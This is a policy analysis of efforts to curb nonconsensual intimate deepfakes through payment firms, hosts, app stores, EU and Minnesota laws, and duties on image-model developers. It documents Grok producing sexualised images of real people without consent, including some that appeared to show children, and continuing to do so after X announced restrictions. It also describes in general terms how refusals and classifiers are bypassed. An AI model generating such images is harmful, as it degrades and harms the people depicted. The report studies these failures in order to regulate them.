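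Complaints did more damage to the software sellers. No later order succeeded on 6 of the 16 accounts that drew a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages are consistent with them. One participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit a single software company that pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened, which left banks no reason to take such clients. The campaign coincided with the collapse of a Latvian bank that several programmes used, which probably accounts for some of the disruption. The medicine sellers were richer and faced less thorough complaints, and most survived.

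The survivors adapted in several ways:

- Fourteen medicine programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for a scan of an identity document, which made undercover buying harder. Genuine customers also gave up, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.
- Some sellers disguised what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90% of medicine payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study almost 70% carried a false one. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.
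- Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their accounts, because only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
- A few tried PayPal or Bitcoin, without much success.

Dishonest payment processors later began filtering out investigators as a service. According to McCoy (2016), they built systems to block test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

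### Applying the lesson to nudify sites

A seller that loses its card account loses sales while it looks for another, along with the money its old provider keeps and the cost of opening the new account. If *r* is its daily revenue, *t* the number of days without card payments, *H* the money held back and *R* the cost of replacement, the total is

*r* × *t* + *H* + *R*.

The average site in Indicator's study earned about $420,000 a year, or $1,150 a day. Suppose that a site whose payment account is closed forfeits 10% of its last 180 days' revenue and needs two weeks and $5,000 to open a new account (these figures are invented). Each closure would cost it about $16,100 in lost sales, $20,700 in forfeited revenue and the $5,000, in total about a tenth of a year's revenue. Most businesses could survive that. Monthly closures, however, would cost it about $276,000 a year, or two-thirds of its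 revenue. Occasional action by payment firms should therefore achieve little, but persistent action might close many sites, as the software campaign seems to have done.

Unlike the spam shops, nudify sites deliver a picture instead of a parcel, so a test purchase takes minutes, and an investigator can use a synthetic photo. But no brand owner has a commercial reason to make thousands of purchases and complaints, so a public authority would have to do that work.

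Other suppliers can also withdraw their services, though sellers can replace most of them more easily than a card account.

| Supplier | What it can withdraw | How fast | How a seller replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network or processor | Card payments | Days to a month | Slowly, or with cryptocurrency |
| Host | The server | Hours | Another host, often the same day |
| Content-delivery firm | Speed and protection from attack | Minutes | A rival firm or a slower site |
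| Domain registry | The web address | A day, once a court orders it | A new address, though old links stop working |
| Single sign-on provider | The "log in with" button | Minutes | Registration by email |
| App store | The listing | Days | A new developer account and a disguised app |
| Advertising network | The adverts | Before they appear | A new advertiser account |
| Search engine | The listing in results | Days | Comparison sites and social media |

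A customer who can't use Google login can register by email in about a minute. Removing Google login may also make customers harder to identify. Google should know which accounts have logged in to a given site, and police with a warrant could use that record to identify customers, whereas a customer who registers with a disposable email address leaves much less evidence.

Cloudflare usually sits between a site and its visitors without hosting the site. If it withdrew, most nudify sites would stay online but load more slowly and be easier to attack. Their hosts would also be easier to identify, because Cloudflare's service hides a server's address. That may be the most useful result, since investigators could then send complaints to the right company.

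### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, where users shared fabricated pornography, mostly of celebrities, was the largest site to disappear after losing a supplier. On 5 May 2025 visitors found a notice that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss made it impossible to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The operators wrote that they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a new version was fake.

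The notice did not identify the provider or explain why it left. The closure came two weeks before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, so the provider may have been anticipating the new offence, but its reason may equally have been commercial or technical. The operators blamed the loss of data, so the site might have moved elsewhere if it had kept a good backup. The next operator whose host is pressed to drop it will probably be better prepared.

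Indicator counted the closure as progress against the spread of deepfakes, but found that making them was as easy as ever. A large forum is harder to rebuild than a nudify site because its value lies in its archive and members, whereas the owner of a nudify site can set up almost all of it again on another server.

### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures with them. Some of the models reproduced real people's faces, and users made intimate deepfakes with them. In 2025 payment firms got Civitai to change its rules within weeks.

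Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment processor by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still allowed content showing real people, but made it harder to find and stopped its creators earning money from it. This was evidently not enough. In the week the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, Civitai announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, but the processor left a day early, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Customers could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week, and cards again the following month.

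That month Civitai also banned models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited both payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Because the two pressures came at the same time, it is unclear which mattered more. Tensor.Art, a rival site, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, citing payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

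The processors in effect split Civitai's business in two. In October, almost five months after its processor left, the company announced a separate site that took cards and focused on non-sexual material (Civitai, 2025). Sexual images stayed on the main site, where customers needed a different currency to generate them.

Users re-uploaded the banned models mentioned earlier to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. The uploads were part of an organised effort to preserve the files, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment firms have little influence over people who give files away, though they can still make it harder to profit from the files.

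### The businesses that lose their accounts

Payment firms were not applying a law against intimate deepfakes. Civitai removed drawn pictures of a fetish, which are lawful in most countries, before it removed models of real people. Lawful adult businesses have faced similar pressure for years. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* reports that in January 2024 the payment processor Stripe added "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses and then dropped WishTender, a site on which adult performers receive gifts. WishTender found another payment firm. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how processors have also put pressure on the video game marketplace Itch.io.

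The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, reported that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses in its survey. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the group thinks the figure understates the problem because many sex workers avoid Stripe altogether. One of its officials told 404 Media that Stripe was banning sex workers while making money from AI platforms that exploited their images (*Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*). The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers.

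A processor can have a financial reason to drop lawful performers while keeping nudify sites. Processors charge high-risk sellers 10% or more of each payment, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. Suppose a processor earns $3,000 a year from a performer who makes $30,000, and $42,000 a year from an average nudify site, and that either account could bring a $100,000 fine. The processor should expect to lose money on the performer once the chance of a fine passes 3%, but on the nudify site only once it passes 42%. A flat penalty therefore pushes out small lawful customers first. A penalty that rose with the processor's income from the account would avoid this, as would a rule that protected processors who had made reasonable checks.

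The businesses that lose their accounts usually have nobody to appeal to. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms give users reasons for removing their posts, but it doesn't cover payment firms. A processor can close an account under its own terms, without having to show that the customer broke any law. After Cloudflare dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that nobody should have the power to do that.

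### Cryptocurrency as a way round

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious way around card networks, and both Civitai and the nudify sites have turned to it. It did not work for the software sellers of 2012, when few customers owned any. Today an intermediary will charge a customer's card, buy the cryptocurrency and pass it to the seller, so the customer may hardly notice. ISD found this arrangement behind many of the card logos on nudify sites.

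Card networks are still involved when a customer pays an intermediary by card. The intermediary needs an acquiring bank like any other merchant, and Visa or Mastercard could require the intermediary to refuse nudify sellers. It should be able to do this, since it has to know where to send the money. But the bank may find it simpler to drop the intermediary, along with all its lawful customers.

Customers who already own cryptocurrency can pay sellers directly, and card networks can't stop them. They are probably a minority of the people who buy a picture for a dollar on impulse, so pressure on payment firms should mainly affect casual customers, as should closing sites.

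### Seizing a web address

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized two web addresses under federal warrants from CFake, a site that published intimate deepfakes of well-known women. Visitors now see a law-enforcement notice. It was the first such seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Act lets the government take property used to commit the publication offence, and prosecutors applied this to the addresses.

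A registry keeps the master list of addresses with a given ending. An American company runs the registry for .com, the ending of both CFake addresses, so a US court could order the change even though the alleged administrator lived in France. A US court may not be able to do the same for an address that ends in a foreign country's code.

Redirecting a site's address leaves its files in place, so an operator who still has them can reopen under another name. In this case, French police also arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June, accusing him of being an administrator. Italian cyber police had alerted the Americans and shared their evidence with France. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of some 14,000 people, 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. Most prosecutions in this field concern far fewer victims. American investigators had interviewed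 one victim in February, so the seizure took at least four months to prepare, and dealing with small sites one by one this way would be slow.

Search engines kept listing seized sites. In an earlier study of members of national parliaments, Shultz and colleagues found 47 search records still pointing to CFake more than a month after it closed, and some remained almost four months later. They also found results from sites that New York State prosecutors had seized. The links no longer lead to images, but the results can still show a woman's name beside the name of a pornographic site.

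### App stores and search engines

Offlimits found no dedicated nudify apps in the two big app stores, but Indicator reported around the same time that nudify tools often had apps in both. A store that reviews only app descriptions will miss disguised apps like the AI companion mentioned earlier.

Euronews (2026) reported more than 705 million total downloads of "deepfake porn apps". A figure that high probably includes general face-swapping and image apps that many people use harmlessly, so it is a poor measure of how many people have made an intimate deepfake. It suggests that much of the problem lies in apps with several uses, which are harder to ban.

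Apple and Google could test photo-editing apps themselves. A reviewer could upload a synthetic picture of a clothed person to each app and check whether it will undress them, both when the app is first submitted and after each update. The developer could recognise the reviewer and behave well during the test, as the spam shops learned to do, so the stores would need to repeat the test from ordinary accounts. The stores typically take a commission on in-app purchases, so they earn money from the apps they miss.

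Search engines have made promises that are hard to verify. Google pledged in 2024 to remove links to nudify sites "at scale" or push them down its results. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish non-profit, found that Google had fallen short, according to The Fuller Project. The comparison sites that Offlimits found are harder to remove or demote, because they don't make the images themselves and may not match a filter designed for nudify tools.

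In October 2025 the European Commission asked Apple and Google how their app stores managed the risk of users downloading harmful apps, including tools for making intimate images without consent. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission sent new requests to both stores, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are based on the Digital Services Act's duties for the largest services. They are an early step and do not necessarily lead to a formal case.

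Outsiders need data to check the answers. The Act entitles researchers to publicly accessible data from the largest services, and Apple and Google supplied it to the research group AlgorithmWatch. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes*, X refused, saying the application had not shown a link to the risks the Act covers.

Australia's industry codes apply to app stores and search engines as well as to nudify services. eSafety, the regulator, announced in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* that it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting these duties for nudify tools. It does not appear to have published a result. As with the age checks on nudify sites, a store could comply and still offer the app to adults.

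### Proposals for legal duties

Most of the action described here was voluntary or depended on a company's own rules. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to impose three legal duties instead.

Under the first proposal, app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars would have a duty of due diligence, requiring them to check whom they serve and act on signs of abuse. The duty would be part of the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. It would create much more work for some suppliers than for others. An acquiring bank already investigates a risky merchant before opening an account, so checking whether its website offers to undress people in photos adds very little work. A registrar sells web addresses automatically for a few dollars each, often before a site has any content, and can do little until someone complains. A sensible law would require payment firms and app stores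 to check customers in advance, and registrars and hosts to respond promptly to complaints.

Their second proposal is liability for failing to prevent abuse, modelled on British law. Under the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Britain has since extended the idea to tax evasion and fraud. The attraction is that prosecutors needn't prove that any manager knew. But the British offences cover people who work for the company or provide services on its behalf, whereas a nudify site is a customer of its payment firm. Legislators would have to extend the model to customers, which is a much larger step. The defence of having reasonable procedures would then matter a great deal, because without it firms would drop any customer who looked risky.

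The third proposal, automatic de-indexing, would require search engines to remove every result for an address once authorities had seized it. This is the easiest of the three to support, because an authority has already made the decision and the search engine only has to follow a list. The seizure itself can still be a mistake, since a judge usually approves the warrant without hearing from the site's owner. In 2010 the US government seized the address of a hip-hop blog, Dajaz1, over alleged copyright infringement, and returned it a year later without bringing charges. Search engines should therefore have to restore the results as soon as an owner recovers the address.

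Someone must still decide which businesses are unlawful. A regulator could do this with the spam researchers' method. It would make test purchases from sites that advertise AI undressing, trace the acquiring banks and publish its list of sellers to card networks, which would have to close the sellers' accounts within a few days. Sellers would receive reasons and could appeal to a court, but their accounts would stay closed in the meantime. The list would exclude adult performers and fetish sites, and payment firms that followed it would not be penalized for serving customers the regulator had not named.

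The EU ban supplies the legal definition that such a list needs, at least for services whose only purpose is to undress people in images. A regulator would find it much harder to list a general image tool that some customers misuse, because closing its account would also cut off its other paying customers.

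## Duties on the developers of image models

The law can require the company behind a general image tool to stop it from producing intimate deepfakes, instead of cutting off the tool. In 2026 the European Union and Minnesota each enacted such a duty. Minnesota's is already on hold because xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, challenged it in court.

### Where a developer can act

An image model learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures, then makes new ones from a written instruction, an uploaded photo or both. A developer has five ways to limit abuse:

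- remove nude pictures from the training data, so that the model never learns to draw them well;
- train the model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter in front of it that does;
- run a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, over each result and block nude ones;
- record which account asked for what, suspend offenders and answer police requests;
- forbid intimate deepfakes in the licence or terms of use.

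All five work to some degree while the model runs on the company's own servers. Most stop working once the company releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Safeguard | Model on the company's servers | Model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Works, with some loss of quality | Lasts until someone trains the model further |
| Refusals | Work, though some wordings slip through | Users can train them away |
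| Output classifier | Works, with errors in both directions | Users can leave it out |
| Account records | Work if the company keeps them | None exist |
| Licence terms | The company can close the account | The company would have to find and sue the user |

Filtering the training data and training the model to refuse requests both change the model file, so these safeguards remain when someone downloads it. In November 2022 Stability AI released a version of its open-weight model Stable Diffusion that it had trained on data with most nudity removed. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. The company loosened the filter within weeks, and many users kept the older version, which the company could not withdraw.

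Classifier errors are easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ask a service for 10 million pictures a day and that 50,000 of the requests are for intimate deepfakes. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 47,500 deepfakes and miss 2,500. It would also block 99,500 lawful pictures, about two-thirds of everything it blocked.

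A determined user can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% after ten. If the company suspends an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 14%. Account records therefore make an imperfect classifier much more useful, especially if opening a new account requires a payment card.

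None of these safeguards can detect consent, because a picture a woman made of herself looks the same as one a stranger made of her. A developer can either ask for proof of consent or refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photo. Refusing is much simpler and blocks few lawful uses, such as trying on underwear virtually.

### What Grok allowed

xAI had most of these safeguards available and chose looser settings than its rivals. In August 2025 it gave Grok's image generator a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December X added a button that let any user edit any picture on the network with Grok, without the permission of the person who had posted it. Users could also reply to a woman's photo and tell Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the result under her photo for everyone to see. In most cases of image-based abuse, separate companies supply the model,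 the app and the platform. Here one corporate group supplied all three.

Several groups tried to count the images. The research group AI Forensics collected some of those Grok posted over Christmas. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for a day. The New York Times and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each estimated a total.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
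|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Collected about 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Counted what Grok's account posted | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days from 31 December | Estimated the share among 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Eleven days from 29 December | Classified 20,000 images drawn at random from 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them appearing to show children |

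CCDH found that about 65% of its sampled images were sexualised, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way in the estimated total. Its figure for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so the true number could easily be 20% higher or lower.

The definitions matter far more than the sampling. CCDH counted people in underwear and swimwear, and did not check whether they had agreed or whether the original photo was already revealing. The newspaper counted only women. So neither total is an estimate of the number of intimate deepfakes as the law defines them, which must be smaller.

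On 9 January X restricted image requests on the network to paying subscribers, although the separate Grok app remained open to others. This linked each request on the network to a payment card, but the British government objected that it turned an unlawful service into a premium one. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

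The second change was incomplete. Reuters journalists uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues, with permission, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts soon after the announcement and for 29 of 43 later in the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same prompts. The test is small, but it is good evidence that stronger safeguards were feasible, since three competitors already had them. It also used photos of real people, which avoided the weakness of audits that use invented ones. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of a person but that users can get around the blocks.

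### The laws that did not quite fit

Regulators reacted quickly, mostly with laws written for other purposes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Both investigations rely on laws that regulate platforms. Ofcom said its powers did not cover images that people made with the separate Grok service and never posted on X.

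In Australia, eSafety opened an investigation into Grok in addition to an earlier one into X. *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), eSafety's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, explains that its codes require services to prevent the generation of child abuse material, but not of fake nudes of adults. Separate codes only keep children from seeing explicit pictures. eSafety could get individual images of adults removed, but it had no rule against the system that produced them.

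Investigations like these are slow. The Commission's previous case against X, partly about its paid blue ticks, took two years to reach a fine of €120 million. X changed Grok about two weeks after the flood began, under pressure from publicity and threatened bans, well before any regulator could have finished a case.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January, arguing, among other things, that Grok was a product with an unsafe design. xAI then sued her for bringing the case outside Texas, where its terms of use require lawsuits to be filed. In March, in a case brought by the organisation Offlimits, a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop offering the undressing function in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed.

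xAI has also gone after its own users. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has begun suing people who, it alleges, evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of others without consent. Such suits reach only a few small offenders, as prosecutions do. But xAI starts with account records, which a victim would need a subpoena to obtain.

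### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) regulates the tools themselves by adding two entries to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Both entries have applied since 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the rule to March 2026, when the member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a ban to a bill that the Commission had proposed for other reasons.

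Point (ba) forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. Point (bb) applies the same ban to child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It exempts people whom national law authorises, such as police officers or testers checking whether a system complies.

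A provider, meaning the business that offers the system, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Nudify services fall into the first category, and a general image generator can fall into the second. The regulation's preamble lists safeguards providers might use, including cleaned training data, refusals, classifiers, usage limits and misuse reporting. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The article sets a stricter standard, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" it.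 With the invented classifier figures above, 2,500 deepfakes a day would still get through. A regulator reading the article strictly might call that a failure, while one following the preamble might accept it if no competitor did better.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. According to the preamble, a system intended for nude pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. When auditors checked the leading nudify sites on the ban's first day, most relied on a box for the customer to tick, which can hardly meet that standard.

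The ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts and sexually explicit acts. It leaves out cartoons, physically impossible bodies and partly nude pictures with the intimate parts covered. The ban therefore allows an ordinary bikini picture, even if the woman never agreed to it, and many of the images in the Grok counts were of this kind. These exclusions protect swimwear shops and satirists, but someone can still humiliate a colleague with a picture that is almost explicit enough to be banned.

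The ban also does little about small offenders. It forbids using a system for this purpose, but the AI Act does not regulate individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone like Molly Kelley's acquaintance, who made images at home and kept them, would probably not break it. Such cases are left to national criminal law. The EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making such images accessible to the public by June 2027, but not creating them and keeping them private.

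The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, it is whichever is lower. The average nudify site in Indicator's study earned about $420,000 a year, so if its owner counts as a small firm, the largest possible fine is about $29,000. A seller could treat that as a minor business expense, so an order to withdraw the service matters more.

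The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. The AI Office is solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest platforms and search engines. Grok appears to qualify on both grounds. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities handle most other systems, including a nudify site that runs on somebody else's open-weight model. People can complain to the authorities, and the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems the AI Office oversees.

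The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, would help developers most if they stated how often an adequate safeguard may fail and how to measure this. A test with volunteers' photos and a fixed set of prompts, like the journalists' test of Grok, would give regulators a failure rate they could compare between companies.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law, *H.F. No. 1606*, is shorter and stricter. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user "nudify" an image with it, or nudify one for the user. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The law also forbids advertising such a service.

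The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 from a company for each unlawful access, download or use. The money pays for grants to organisations that support crime victims. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Because the law sets no fixed sum, she has to prove her losses, and she also has to find out which service made the picture.

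The law applies only to violations from 1 August 2026, so it came too late for Kelley. Had it applied to her case, she would have had a claim against the service her acquaintance used, if she could have identified it.

It differs from the European ban mainly in having no exception for consent and no defence of reasonable safeguards. Without a consent exception, a service could break the law by letting a man edit a photo of himself. A company with safeguards could argue that it does not "allow" what it tries hard to block, but the word is vague and each mistake could cost half a million dollars.

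The law is broader still because its definition of intimate parts, taken from the state's sexual assault law, includes the groin and inner thigh as well as the buttocks and breast. Turning a photo of someone in jeans into a realistic one of the same person in running shorts might therefore count. That breadth makes the law better suited than the European ban to the bikini pictures that Grok produced, but much harder to defend against a free-speech challenge.

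### xAI's challenge

AI Challenge Watch's docket summary for *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026 and asked for an emergency order two days later. The company argued that the law restricts speech based on its content and is overbroad. American courts can strike down a law as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may legitimately forbid.

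xAI gave examples. It already prohibits nude deepfakes without consent, it said, but the law would also affect satirical pictures and restored or animated family photographs, according to MPR News (2026). It planned to limit its service in Minnesota if the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the complaint also attacked the definition of intimate parts for including parts of the body that people routinely show in public.

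Minnesota replied that the law is narrowly tailored to curb nonconsensual sexual imagery, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). It also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. Publicly, the state has stressed how much child sexual abuse material tools like Grok generate.

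Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, answers that such material was already illegal and that the new law is not limited to it. He compares the law with an earlier Minnesota statute against sharing private sexual images. The state's Supreme Court upheld that statute in 2020 under strict scrutiny, a test that a speech restriction passes only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The statute passed because it required intent and the absence of consent, and because it exempted journalism, medicine, education and commercial images, all limits that the nudification law lacks.

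The comparison is persuasive on consent, which the legislature could have addressed in one sentence. It is weaker on the other points, because the earlier statute punishes people for sharing pictures, while the new one regulates a commercial tool. A court might treat the design of a tool as ordinary business conduct, like the design of a car, and apply a more lenient test. The central question of the case is whether making software that generates pictures counts as speech, and no judge has answered it yet.

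Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July and a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. He held that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage, that it had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him as writing that the constitutional issues "are complex".

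xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold for the duration of the appeal, in a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Since the order gives no reasons, it says little about how the appeal will end, though courts rarely suspend a law that they think will easily survive. The suit names only the attorney general, so a victim may still be able to bring her own claim in the meantime.

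The other possible obstacle is the 1996 law that shields platforms, which Minnesota's statute states it does not alter. AI Challenge Watch lists only free-speech arguments for xAI's case. The 1996 law would be hard for xAI to use as a defence, because it covers information that somebody else provides, and Grok generates the picture itself. Ron Wyden, a senator who helped write the law, has said that it does not protect what a company's own AI produces. xAI could reply that the user supplied both the photo and the instruction. A site that hosts tools uploaded by others would have a much stronger claim to protection, and such sites matter most for models that anyone can download.

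### When the weights are public

If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer does not receive their requests, so it cannot refuse them, and there is no account to close. Users usually adapt such a model to draw a particular person's face by adding a small file, called a variant here.

Variants spread easily because their files are small enough to share in seconds. A layer of a model is a table of numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. A variant stores two thin tables, one with *m* rows and *r* columns and the other with *r* rows and *n* columns, and adds their product to the original. This takes *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*. If *m* and *n* are both 1,000 and *r* is 8, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The developer of the original model plays no part in making the variant.

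*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the metadata, such as titles, tags and download counts, of thousands of public model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified almost 35,000 that reproduced identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many had labels suggesting a sexual purpose. Making a variant took as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

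These figures do not measure the number of intimate deepfakes. One person may download hundreds of variants and use few of them, and some people use them for harmless fan art. The figures also exclude all variants that people kept to themselves or shared in private groups, which probably include most of those depicting classmates and colleagues.

The study came out in May 2025, the month Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment firms. Users then re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the Oxford total. The two sets may not overlap completely, but the comparison suggests that a host's ban removes many variants from easy public reach, at least for a while.

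A duty could attach to several people after a model's release, and they differ greatly in how easily the law can reach them.

The original developer is easy to find, but can act effectively only before publishing the model. It can filter the training data and test how easily a little further training restores what the filter removed. After publication, it can improve later versions but not the copies already on people's computers. The EU's regulation allows for this by requiring corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, including by open-source release.

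Somebody who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, may be liable in Europe. Köver explains that this person becomes responsible for the modified model as a new system. This seems fair, but the responsible person is again an anonymous individual with few assets.

The companies that host the variants, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, are the most promising targets. They are easy to identify, and Oxford researchers found tens of thousands of offending files from the files' public descriptions alone. A host could do the same search every day. Uploaders would start disguising the names, but that would also make the files harder for strangers to find. eSafety has already got Hugging Face to change its terms. Account holders must now take steps to keep their models from generating child abuse or pro-terror material, and the company must enforce this. A matching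 rule for models of real adults would fill a clear gap.

A business that runs an open-weight model for paying customers is the provider of an AI system, even if someone else trained the model. The EU ban therefore still applies to a nudify site that downloaded its software.

How far the ban applies to the original developer depends on two unsettled terms. The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from its list of forbidden practices. However, the ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a bare model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds parts such as an interface. A developer who publishes only the weights might therefore not be covered. The ban also does not apply to the developer if producing the images takes "significant technical modification". Adding a ready-made variant is a modification, but it can take only a few clicks. If the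 final guidelines treat it as insignificant, developers of open models may be responsible for images made with variants that other people created.

AlgorithmWatch warned during the negotiations against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, it feared that this would stifle independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The concern is justified for unforeseeable misuse. It is less convincing when a developer trains a model on large amounts of pornography and publishes it without testing, because abuse is then easy to predict.

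Minnesota's law exempts tools that require a user's technical skill, which it defines as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in controlling the result. Traditional photo editing is clearly exempt, and an open-weight model that takes an evening to install may be too. But the same model could later lose its exemption if the software for running it became easier to use.

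### Strict liability, reasonable safeguards or a ban

Legislators can choose among three main forms of duty. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. A duty of reasonable safeguards makes the developer liable only for careless design, and a ban forbids the product.

An invented example shows how they differ for a general image service that earns $10 million a year before any spending on safety. Without safeguards, its users make 10,000 intimate deepfakes a year, each causing $5,000 of harm. Safeguards costing $500,000 a year would reduce the number to 500 deepfakes.

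| Rule | What the company does | Its yearly profit | Harm that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | $10 million | $50 million |
| Reasonable safeguards | Installs them | $9.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Strict liability | Installs them and pays for the rest | $7 million | None, if every victim claims |
| Outright ban | Closes | None | None from this service |

Strict liability and the duty of safeguards lead to the same precautions here but differ in who bears the remaining $2.5 million. Under strict liability, no regulator has to decide what precautions are reasonable, and a company that finds a better filter saves money by using it. But if the service earned only $2 million, strict liability would force it to close. That could be a loss to society, because the company's profit doesn't include what lawful users gain beyond the price they pay.

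Strict liability also works only on developers who can pay and whom victims can identify. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay damages with. It would have to stop publishing models, while an anonymous developer abroad would carry on. Since nudify sites rarely name the model they use, most victims could not show whose model made the picture. From 2 December the EU requires companies to mark AI-made pictures in a form that software can read. That may help if the mark identifies the service, but a home user can run a model that adds no mark.

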